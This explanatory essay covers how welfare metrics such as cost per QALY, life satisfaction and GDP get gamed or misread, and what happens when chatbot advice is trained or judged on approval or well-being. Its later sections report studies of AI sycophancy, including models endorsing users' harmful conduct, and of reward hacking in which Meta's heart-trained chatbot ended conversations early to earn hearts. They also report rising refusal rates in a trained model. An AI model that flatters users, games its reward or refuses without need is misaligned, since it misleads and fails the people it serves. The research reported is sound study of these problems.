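The guarantee requires that the optimizer waste no resources, so it may reduce an omitted good only to increase one that the metric covers. The optimizer must also change the world slowly enough for people to revise the metric in time, and it must not obstruct the revision. But welfare metrics change slowly, and NICE's health weights and threshold were decades old. Someone also has to know how valuable the omitted goods have become, which usually means measuring them in some other way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the ministry can in theory reach the best possible outcome if it combines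 regular updates with protection for whatever the current metric omits.

Combining measures helps if they have different faults. Suppose another department has a metric that covers jobs and community life, and the ministry maximizes the sum of the two metrics. The sum is highest with 2 units for health, 8 for jobs and 2 for community life, which gives a true value of 5.66. This is well above the 4.90 from the original metric, but still below 6.00 because the sum counts jobs twice. If the other department's metric also ignored community life, adding it wouldn't have helped.

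The same applies to random error. Averaging four measures halves the typical error if their errors are independent and similar in size, but it doesn't reduce any error they share. Heavy-tailed errors also weaken the benefit, since a single error of 100 points still adds 25 to an average of four. The median would reduce the effect of a single outlier, provided the measures are on a common scale. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combined measures could be an important defense, but leave how best to combine them to future work.

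### Assumptions that are hard to verify for welfare metrics

To learn how heavy the tails of a metric's errors are, the ministry would need to know the true value of many policies, including unusual ones. It can compare QALYs with WELLBYs, but it can't tell from a disagreement which is wrong, and both may share an error even when they agree. The Treasury also based the monetary value of one partly on that of the other, so those values aren't independent.

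Past decisions provide little evidence about extremes. Wailoo and colleagues, for example, had data on 91 decisions made under NICE's severity weights. An error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions would have about a 9% chance of appearing in a sample that size, and analysts might not recognize it if it did. Life satisfaction has the advantage that an answer can't be wrong by more than 10 points. But analysts multiply the answers by the number of people affected and the years an effect lasts, and their estimates of those numbers have no such limit.

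Some of the conditions for the result on omitted goods are easier to verify. Every health budget is limited, so staff and money are clearly shared. It is much harder to list everything that matters, or to say how low trust or the state of nature could fall before the loss outweighs any gain in income.

The assumption of limited resources can also be challenged, particularly for GDP, because growth can increase the resources available for everything. If growth raised the ministry's staff time from 12 units to 18, and the ministry still gave none of it to community life, true value would be 6.00, the same as under the best division of the original 12 units. If staff time rose only to 14 units, true value would be 5.29, which is still lower than at the start.

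## How these metrics have been gamed and misread in practice

Past cases give some idea of how large the errors in a welfare metric are, which theory can't show. People have moved all three numbers without making anyone healthier, happier or richer. Some did it deliberately, while others produced a misleading figure by following the official rules or making a routine choice about a survey's layout. It is often hard to tell whether the distortion was deliberate, because an optimistic forecast looks the same whether or not the forecaster believed it.

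### Who pays for a cost-per-QALY study

Companies that want a health service to buy a drug often pay for the analysis of whether it is good value. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, of which 30% had industry funding. The main result was below $50,000 per QALY in 78% of the industry-funded analyses and 65% of the others. Among treatments that worked better than the alternative but cost more, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in industry-funded analyses, after adjustments for disease and study design. A reduction of that size would turn a cost per QALY of £45,000 into about £30,000, enough to bring a drug within NICE's limit.

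This doesn't prove that companies distort their results, since they may mostly pay for studies of products they expect to do well. That explanation is less convincing for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. According to *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every company-funded study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including rival statins. Two statins can't each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices.

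The cleanest comparison has two teams analyze the same drug. In Canada, manufacturers submit an economic model for each new cancer drug, and a panel of independent health economists changes the assumptions it finds doubtful and runs the model again. Saluja, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, collected both sets of results for 73 uses of cancer drugs:

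| | Manufacturers | Panel's low estimate | Panel's high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per QALY | $134,241 | $166,382 | $365,018 |
| Share of drug uses under $100,000 per QALY | 34% | 22% | 5% |

The manufacturer's figure was below even the panel's low estimate in 52 of the 73 cases. Saluja and colleagues think the panel is unlikely to be the biased party, because the academic reviewers differed from drug to drug and were independent of both the companies and the payers.

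The manufacturers and the panel mostly agreed about costs but disagreed about how many QALYs the drugs add. The panel's most common objection, raised in 50 cases, was that the manufacturer had counted benefits too far into the future. In some models, patients survived for 30 or 40 years, which the panel considered clinically implausible.

An invented example shows how much assumptions about long-term survival can change a drug's cost per QALY. A drug costs an extra $100,000 and adds 0.5 QALYs during its trial, or $200,000 per QALY. The manufacturer then assumes that an extra 5% of patients will live another 30 years at a health weight of 0.8. That adds 0.05 × 30 × 0.8 = 1.2 QALYs and cuts the cost per QALY to about $59,000. If those patients live only 10 more years, the figure is about $111,000. No trial has followed patients long enough to show which assumption is right, so an analyst can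 choose the longer period in good faith.

Xie and Zhou's results also suggest that industry funding influences results mainly through modeling. They found a significant gap between industry-funded and other studies when the analysis relied on a model, but not when it used patient data collected alongside a trial. There were fewer trial-based studies, so they could have missed a smaller gap there. General quality ratings don't help much in detecting this influence, because industry-funded studies were more likely than others to score above 5 out of 7.

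Some mistakes are unintentional. When there are more than two treatments, analysts should compare each one with the next best option. *Frequency of ICER Miscalculation and Misinterpretation in Published Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (McCord, Mikhaylova and colleagues) investigates how often published studies get this wrong. Suppose an old drug costs £10,000 and adds 1 QALY, and a new one costs £40,000 and adds 1.5. The new drug costs about £26,700 per QALY compared with no treatment, which passes NICE's test. But it should be compared with the old drug, and it then costs £30,000 for an extra half a QALY, or £60,000 per QALY, which fails.

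### Whether results cluster below the threshold

If analysts adjust their assumptions until a drug passes, results should pile up just below the cost-effectiveness limit. Bell, Urbach and colleagues (2006), in *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies*, looked for signs of this in 1,433 ratios from 494 studies. Half of the ratios were below $20,000 per QALY, 18% were between $20,000 and $50,000, and only 11% were between $50,000 and $100,000.

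Bell and colleagues offer three explanations for the shortage of middling results. The shortage may reflect the real range of treatments, perhaps because companies drop products that look like poor value. Researchers and journals may find middling results dull. Or analysts may build models to get favorable results, and sponsors may suppress unfavorable ones.

There are about nine ratios per $1,000 between $20,000 and $50,000, and three per $1,000 between $50,000 and $100,000. Any collection with many cheap treatments and a long tail of expensive ones would show a similar decline. The bands are too wide to reveal a cluster at $49,000, and a proper test would compare narrow bands on either side of the limit.

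Even a clear cluster of results just under the cost-effectiveness threshold wouldn't prove manipulation. *Endogenous cost-effectiveness analysis and health care technology adoption* (Jena and Philipson, 2013) points out that the cost in the ratio is a price the company sets. A company that cuts its price until the drug just passes produces the same pattern as one that exaggerates its survival forecast, but the price cut saves the health service money.

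Analysts outside NICE also have some choice of limit. The blog Healthcare Economist describes a study of American practice in which the share of analyses using a limit of $150,000 per QALY rose from zero in the 1990s to 26%, and industry-funded analyses tended to cite higher limits. Inflation and changing views of what health is worth may explain part of the rise.

NICE has its own independent assessors. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), a report by the drug industry's association, the ABPI, found that the figure NICE's committees used was closer to the assessors' than to the company's in 70% of topics in 2024–25, up from 55% a year earlier. The ABPI presents this as a problem for access to medicines. The finding also suggests that the assessors' checks affect decisions.

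### How a question about politics lowered life evaluations

From January 2008, Gallup phoned 1,000 Americans a day and asked them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. This is close to the life satisfaction question, though it doesn't use the word "satisfied". Oddly, the average rating fell sharply on the day of the 2008 presidential election, and by the spring of 2009 it had more than recovered from the financial crisis while unemployment was still rising.

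The economist Angus Deaton, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), traced the oddities to the order of the questions. Gallup had been asking about voting and the president just before the ladder question, and it changed those political questions as the election went on. Gallup had noticed the jumps too, and in January 2009 it began leaving the political questions out for a random half of respondents. Those who were asked them rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than those who were not.

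In April, Gallup added a question in between asking people to think about their personal lives, and the gap fell to less than 0.1. The average for people asked about politics jumped, and no event that day could explain it.

The effect is enormous next to anything a government is likely to achieve:

| Change | Effect on the 0–10 ladder |
|---|---|
| Political questions first | −0.6 |
| Political questions first, with a question in between | Less than −0.1 |
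| Losing a job (for that person) | About −0.8 |
| US unemployment rising from 4.8% to 10.6% (national average) | At most −0.05 |
| Doubling GDP per person | About +0.6 |

The unemployment figures follow from Deaton's remark that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to match the effect of the political questions. They leave out the fear that a recession causes among people who keep their jobs. The GDP figure comes from comparing countries, so it may overstate the effect of growth within a single country.

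GiveWell's estimate for group therapy in Africa, the kind of program a ministry might fund, implies that the person treated gains about 1.1 WELLBYs over the years the benefit lasts. A change in survey question order that lasted a year would cancel out more than half of that gain. At the Treasury's standard value, the change would look like a loss of £7,800 per person.

Gallup's statisticians knew that earlier questions can affect later answers, and they asked the political questions first to protect the election polls, not to game the life evaluation figures. But anyone who relied on the uncorrected figures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the economy. After Deaton's corrections, life evaluation at the end of 2010 had still not returned to its January 2008 level.

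The corrections involve some guesswork. Gallup asked everyone about politics throughout 2008, so Deaton estimated that year's ladder scores from people's answers about their standard of living. Those answers were biased too. People who had heard the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living, even though about 16 questions separated the standard-of-living question from the ladder.

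Question order matters much less in a randomized trial, because a shift shared by both groups cancels out. It is mainly a problem for comparisons between different surveys, or between years of a survey whose question order has changed. A government would use these comparisons to claim that the country has become more satisfied.

### Coaching people to give high ratings

An institution can also ask respondents for better answers. In Britain's National Student Survey, final-year students rate their courses, and newspapers use the results in university league tables. In 2008, BBC News reported on a recording of psychology staff at Kingston University telling students to give a 5, then the top score, to anything they thought deserved a 4, saying that students elsewhere were doing the same. The staff also warned that employers would think less of a Kingston degree if the university came bottom.

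The body that funded English universities removed the department's results from that year's survey. The survey measured satisfaction with a course rather than with life, but the same method would work on any rating. The method was also more effective than an ordinary bribe, because the students themselves stood to gain from a high score. Patients who want a therapy program to keep its funding have a similar incentive to rate it highly.

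The Kingston case is unusual mainly because the coaching was recorded. An analyst who had only the answers couldn't have told a coached 5 from a sincere one.

### GDP growth in autocracies

Governments have a reason to exaggerate economic growth, and in an autocracy there are fewer journalists, opposition politicians and independent officials to stop them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) estimates how much they exaggerate by comparing official figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and the light is hard for a government to fake.

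Using data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez found that autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research gives the example of an economy that grows by 2% a year and reports 2.7%. Over 21 years, it would appear to have grown by 75% when it had grown by 52%.

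Autocracies might have less light per unit of output for innocent reasons, such as a different mix of industries. Martinez adjusted for many such differences, including how developed each country was, and the gap remained. It was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate their GDP and faced fewer constraints.

In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez explains that the excess growth is concentrated in government spending and public investment, which outsiders can't verify. He found no such exaggeration in international trade, where other countries keep their own records of the same shipments. Differences in lighting alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But the 35% is an average, so we can't conclude from it that any particular country's figure is false.

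The exaggeration changes which countries look successful. Official figures put only five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period, but Martinez's adjustment raises that number to ten.

### Ireland's 26% growth

GDP can also mislead when everyone follows the rules. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* notes that companies may produce goods in one country and report the income in another. In the best-known case, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced in July 2016 that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, which the economist Paul Krugman mocked as "leprechaun economics".

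Ireland reported GDP growth of 26% for 2015, largely because a few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries. When factories abroad made products under contract for those subsidiaries, the sales counted as Irish exports, and much of the profit counted as Irish output. Employment and household spending in Ireland grew far less than GDP. Government debt fell sharply as a share of GDP, although the state owed about as much as before.

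The statisticians had applied international accounting standards correctly, and the companies' main aim was presumably to pay less tax, so GDP could rise without anyone trying to raise it. The statistics office responded by creating modified gross national income, which removes the largest distortions of this kind and was about 30% lower than GDP for 2016. The ministry would need to know which figure it was looking at before crediting any policy with the boom.

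### Britain's overuse of the benefit-cost ratio

Officials can calculate a number honestly and still rely on it too much. In Britain, they often summarize a project by its benefit-cost ratio, the value of its expected benefits divided by its costs. Local and regional leaders complained for years that the Treasury's methods held back investment outside London and the south-east of England. The findings of a 2025 review included "continued over-emphasis" on these ratios in decisions.

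HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) reports that under the new Green Book of February 2026, a single ratio is no longer enough to judge whether a project is good value. Officials shouldn't reject a project because its ratio is below a fixed number, and a project with a ratio below 1 may still be worth funding if it has large benefits that nobody can price. They should also use ratios only to compare ways of reaching the same objective, so the ministry couldn't use them to choose between hip replacements and a youth club.

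Fixed cut-offs also deserve distrust because the benefit-cost ratio depends on assumptions that experts still debate. In June 2026, two economists commissioned by the Treasury recommended lowering the standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3.0%. Suppose a flood barrier costs £100 million today and prevents £250 million of damage in 30 years. Its ratio is 0.89 at the current rate and 1.03 at the proposed one. The Treasury says it will consider the recommendation and respond later.

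The Treasury is also testing a way to assess related projects together, in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth. Assessing a rail line alone may leave out the value of the houses it makes possible.

The reform creates a risk that a minister who wants a weak project for political reasons will justify it with benefits that don't appear in the ratio. The Treasury's answer is to require rigorous scrutiny of projects with low ratios and to publish the business cases for major projects, so outsiders can see the reasoning. It acknowledges that the new approach is not yet routine across government.

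### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change how it ranked posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". He justified the change with well-being research suggesting that people feel better when they use social media to connect with people they care about than when they passively read or watch.

Software can't observe whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook counted actions it could observe. The Wall Street Journal, which obtained internal documents, reported in September 2021 that a "like" was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a share without comment was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The company adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Its software then predicted which posts would earn the most points and placed those higher in people's feeds.

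Arguments also produce long comments. According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. The researchers proposed fixes, and Facebook adopted some, including for posts about politics and health. But the Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted extending one of the fixes if it would substantially reduce interactions.

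Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades and that its ranking wasn't their source. The documents are good evidence of how publishers and parties responded to the score, but they don't measure whether the change left users more or less satisfied with their lives. The original research may well have been right about conversations between friends, but it gave little reason to expect the same benefit from comments that software was built to elicit.

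This case combined an honest mistake with deliberate gaming. Facebook assumed that a pattern seen in ordinary use would hold once its software was choosing posts for the comments they would draw. Publishers and political parties then learned what the software rewarded and tailored their posts to it.

### Who moved each number, and what exposed it

| Number | Who moved it, and how | What it took | What exposed it |
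|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per QALY | Drug companies, with optimistic survival forecasts | A different assumption in a model | Independent economists who reran the model |
| Life evaluation | Gallup, by asking about politics first | A different question order | A random split of the questionnaire |
| Student satisfaction | Lecturers, by coaching students | A short talk | A recording |
| GDP in autocracies | Governments, by overstating growth | Control of the statistics office | Satellite images |
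| Irish GDP | Multinationals, by moving patents | Legal and accounting work | Employment and household spending |
| Facebook's score | Publishers and parties, with angrier posts | A change of tone | Facebook's own researchers |

Most of these changes took far less effort than the real improvement they imitated. Gallup raised average life evaluation by 0.6 points for half its sample by adding one question, an increase that would otherwise require roughly doubling national income.

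GDP and QALY figures were hardest to distort where somebody else held a record. Autocracies didn't inflate their trade figures, and industry-funded studies based on trial data showed no significant bias. Nobody else keeps a record of how satisfied a person is, so outsiders can check how a life satisfaction survey was run but not whether an answer is true.

The speed of the check also matters. Canada's panel corrects a manufacturer's model before anyone decides whether to fund the drug. Gallup collected a year of distorted answers before it split its sample, and Martinez published his estimate nine years after his data ended. Facebook's researchers noticed the problem while the ranking was in use, but by then it had been choosing posts for well over a billion people.

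## What happens when AI advice is trained or judged on well-being

Facebook's ranking software could only choose among posts people had already written, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so a training signal can change everything about them, including their content and tone. The effects could reach many people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships.

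A developer who wanted this advice to improve people's lives could train or judge a model on several signals:

| Signal | Delay | Cost of one score | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's approval of an answer, such as a heart or a thumbs-up | Seconds | Almost nothing | Developers train on it |
| A grader's score for traits such as concern for human welfare | Seconds | Some computing time | OpenAI has trained experimental models on it |
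| Continued use of the chatbot | Days or weeks | Almost nothing | Meta used it to help choose a reward |
| Well-being that the user reports later | Weeks or more | A survey and the user's time | Researchers judge chatbots on it, and some propose training on it |

The two fastest signals suit training best, but they measure how an answer looks to a user or a grader. Only the slowest is based on how people say they are doing after they have had time to act on the advice.

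### How often chatbots take the user's side

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a March 2026 study in *Science* by the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues. They gave 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, several sets of questions about personal dilemmas. One set had 2,000 prompts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had agreed that each of these posters was in the wrong.

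On the general dilemmas and the Reddit cases, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. If people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. Cheng's team also gave the models thousands of statements about harmful conduct, including lies and crimes, and the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time. They often used neutral, academic language to do so. When a user described deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model credited the user with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

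The researchers then had more than 2,400 people chat with flattering and less flattering models. People trusted the flattering ones more and were more willing to use them again. Chatting with the flattering models also left people more convinced they were right and less inclined to apologize. Yet people called both kinds of model objective equally often, so their ratings can't be relied on to correct the flattery.

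These are attitudes after a conversation, not evidence of what happened to anyone's relationships. A Reddit forum's verdict also isn't the ground truth about who behaved badly. But the study does show which way approval pushes a model. A second paper called *Position*, on training language models for well-being, reports that leading models are about 40% more likely to reinforce incorrect beliefs than versions without training on human preferences.

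### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta tested approval as a reward on real users. People who use its chatbot, Meta AI, can hold down on an answer to add a heart, or "love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a million answers to train a reward model that predicts which ones will get a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

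Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The smaller weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so the larger increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers.

The answers became noticeably more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts grew, and safety scores fell in both heart-trained versions, although the paper's introduction says that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues favor the smaller weight, which lowered helpfulness only slightly.

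Han and colleagues also found reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward without doing what the developers wanted. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the largest weight began to end conversations unnecessarily. Too much training on hearts can produce closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also lowered the scores of some appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

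The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. It is harder to tell how much a heart reflects the well-being of the person who gives it.

### Continued use as a signal

Meta answered that people who gave hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after their first visit, even after adjustment for how much they had used it on the first day. This may only mean that people who like the chatbot both give hearts and come back. People may also return because the advice worked, or because it didn't and they still have the problem.

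*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala) explored that second possibility in a 2026 simulation. A simulated person's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a hidden total of harm. Agents trained to maximize engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state. The simulation assumes that repeated comfort does harm, so it can't show that chatbots make real people lonelier. But it shows that an engagement reward gives a model no reason to avoid that harm if it exists.

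### A trial that asked people weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured later well-being directly. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. About 95% returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

Each person first chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem in their chosen area, and one talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests instead. The eight advice groups covered every combination of three settings:

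- The instructions to the model put extra emphasis on safety, or they didn't.
- The model gave specific, practical advice, or more general advice.
- The model had the person's background details and survey answers, or it didn't.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. The questionnaires covered mood, sleep, anxiety, depression and other parts of well-being, and included the Office for National Statistics' well-being questions. Such a score usually has a standard deviation close to 1, so the differences below are small. Brackets give 95% intervals.

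| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| People who said they had followed the advice | 75.6% in the advice groups, 59.5% in the hobby group |
| Well-being just after the chat: advice compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Well-being weeks later: advice compared with hobbies | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Well-being weeks later: personalized compared with other advice | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Well-being weeks later: personalized advice compared with hobbies | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

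People readily acted on the advice, but weeks later they were no better off than people who had talked about gardening or football. The interval makes an advantage of more than about 0.04 unlikely, so this is stronger evidence against a benefit than a null result from a small trial would be.

The short-term dip is a difference between the groups that got advice and the group that talked about hobbies. The paper's summary says that advice temporarily reduced well-being, while its discussion says that talking about hobbies temporarily raised it. So at least part of the dip may be a boost that the advice groups didn't get. A model trained on how people feel at the end of a conversation would learn to avoid their problems and ask about their hobbies.

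Personalization had a small benefit and raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But personalized advice only matched the hobby chat, and Luettgau and colleagues think it probably offset the negative effect of discussing a problem rather than making people better off.

People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. For GPT-4o's suggestions about hobbies, the gap between people who followed them and people who didn't was 0.17. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who were ready to make changes anyway were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

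People also weren't much more cautious when the problem was serious. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still followed the advice, and the researchers found no clear link between following it and how much was at stake. Little of the advice seems to have been bad, which makes this less alarming. Luettgau and colleagues built a filter that replaced potentially harmful answers before anyone saw them. On later review, 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one.

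### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than calling a friend or doing nothing. It covered one conversation per person, with one model, in one country. The researchers deliberately avoided the long or crisis-driven conversations that have caused the most concern. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

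An average can also hide harm to a few people. Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted the people whose depression or anxiety worsened enough to cross a clinical threshold or count as a reliable deterioration. Some people's symptoms get worse in any three weeks, and about 6% to 8% of each group worsened this much, with no clear difference between the advice and hobby groups.

### Why later well-being is a poor reward for single answers

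A developer might still want to train on what people report weeks later, since it is closest to the goal. The difficulty is separating the effect of an answer from everything else that happens to the person. The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (80% power).

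| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The British trial could find its 0.05 gain from personalization with just under 1,000 people on each side because it also measured everyone before the chat. Most of the variation between people is already there at the start, so looking at changes removes it. The widths of the trial's intervals imply that changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4, which lowers the number needed from 6,300 to roughly 1,000. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal power analysis before the trial and based its size on similar studies.

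They paid people at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second. If each session took half an hour, comparing two groups of 6,300 people each would cost about £190,000 in payments, and two groups of 1,000 about £30,000. A large AI company can easily afford to compare two versions of a model this way before a release.

Training is different because it needs a score for each answer. Suppose one answer would leave a user 0.05 standard deviations better off than another. The developer shows each answer to a different user, waits three weeks and rewards the answer whose user reports higher well-being. Chance alone would reward the better answer 50% of the time. This method would reward it about 51% of the time, or about 53% if the developer instead compared how much each user's well-being had changed.

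The wait also adds up, because each training step starts from the model that the last step produced. With a two-week wait at every step, DeepSeek-AI's 10,400-step training run would take 400 years. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch between slow changes in well-being and fast AI training among the main obstacles to designing AI for well-being.

A developer could avoid most of the wait by surveying many users once, training a reward model to predict their later well-being, and using its predictions as the reward, as Meta did with hearts. But Han and colleagues warn that very delayed signals can be much harder to predict from an answer than hearts are. Training would also exploit the reward model's errors, as Goodhart's law suggests, and the developer would need a new survey to detect this.

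Effects that are hard to detect can still be worth having. If a standard deviation is about two points of life satisfaction, a gain of 0.05 standard deviations is 0.1 points. Over three weeks, that is about 0.006 WELLBYs, or £75 per user at the Treasury's standard value, and £75 million for a million users.

### Asking graders to predict the benefit

Graders can predict whether an answer will help instead of waiting to find out. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Chahal and colleagues collected replies to 50 posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline from Reddit users, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, compared the replies without knowing where they came from. Both models ranked above the most popular human reply, and their lead grew when the graders judged likely long-term benefit.

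GPT-4o also gave the advice in the British trial, which left people no better off than a chat about hobbies did. Both results can be right, since Kumar and colleagues compared advice with other advice. But their raters were guessing at the long-term benefit, and the guesses were somewhat unstable, since small changes in how the researchers asked for a preference changed how the models ranked.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

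*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an experiment, reported by OpenAI in June 2026, that used graded behavior as a reward. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, planning for what could go wrong, and patience about keeping future options open. The trait closest to concern for welfare is "human-protective helpfulness", completing tasks in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity.

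A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in settings such as medicine, law, teaching and business. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user can't find a study the model cited on turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. A good answer has to withdraw the claim and avoid inventing new sources.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and standard material made up the rest. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the result with a model that had the same amount of training on standard material alone:

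| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score on seven of the traits | Up from 0.41 to 0.61 |
| 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and health advice | Better on 44, by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53 |
| Statistically clear changes among the 53 | 30 improvements, 3 declines |
| Refusals on a set of safety and health tests | Up from 13.2% to 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | Up from 1.5% to 2.7% |

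In one test conversation, a user is about to stop taking a sedative and wants only film recommendations. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The ordinary model just listed films, while the trained model warned about the danger, suggested asking a doctor or pharmacist about a gradual reduction, and then recommended gentle films.

The gains carried over to subjects outside the training data. A model trained on beneficial behavior only in health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on coding tasks. These gains came from the reward criteria rather than the subject matter. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no clear improvement on any of the ten tests used for this comparison.

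The trained model was also less affected by an instruction to play a bad medical adviser, which cut its average score on five health tests by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. This suggests that a graded reward can produce fairly lasting behavior, at least when the criteria are varied and specific.

### What OpenAI's graders assume

The reward depends on the criteria being right. Experts would mostly agree on the criteria for a false medical citation or a dangerous drug withdrawal, but other criteria are closer to political positions. These include the traits of preferring open criteria and "distributed voice" over decisions by people with rank or prestige, and of protecting whoever has less power. Many people share these values, but a higher score on them shows that the model behaves more as OpenAI specified. Someone who values deference to elders or commanders could reasonably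 see that as a change for the worse.

The criteria also stand in for effects on users that nobody measured. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, the trained model scored a perfect 1.0, up from 0.825, and its refusal rate rose from 7% to 40%. A refusal might encourage a lonely person to call a friend, or it might leave them with nobody to talk to, and the test doesn't measure which happens. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, though, since the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused.

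Training included human-protective helpfulness, but it was not among the seven traits the researchers scored directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about honesty, caution and fairness than about concern for welfare. Jagadeesh and colleagues present the traits as a starting point and say that wider society should help decide which values AI systems have.

### The case for training on flourishing

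Some researchers want developers to go further and make people's long-term well-being an explicit goal. *Position* proposes adding long-run measures to training, such as whether people reach their goals and how much they regret their choices. Users could choose whether a model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and the model would explain why it was pushing back. The paper also calls for ways to challenge users without being paternalistic.

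*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. A model can pass every safety test and still flatter people, or give quick answers to someone who would rather understand the subject. Training on preferences doesn't fix this, because people often prefer the flattery and the quick answer.

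Laukkonen and colleagues want studies that follow users over long periods. Since such data are hard to collect, they also suggest short-term signs that might predict flourishing. One is whether people feel more independent, more capable and better connected to others. Another is whether someone finishes a task with the model's help while learning to do it alone. A developer could score these within days. But each would be another proxy checker, and would need long studies to show that it predicts flourishing.

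The same paper also warns that a system successfully trained toward a single measure, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the lives it is meant to improve, since good lives can include struggle and moral conflict. People may also value things other than their own well-being. For example, someone who asks whether their novel is good may want the truth even if it makes them miserable.

### Who decides what counts as flourishing

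If a few companies train the models that billions of people use, their idea of a good life could become everybody's default. Laukkonen and colleagues call this a values chokepoint. They contrast it with a system where many institutions and communities adapt models to their own values, and users can choose whether to get guidance at all. China has openly chosen central control, and its rules require generative AI to reflect the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

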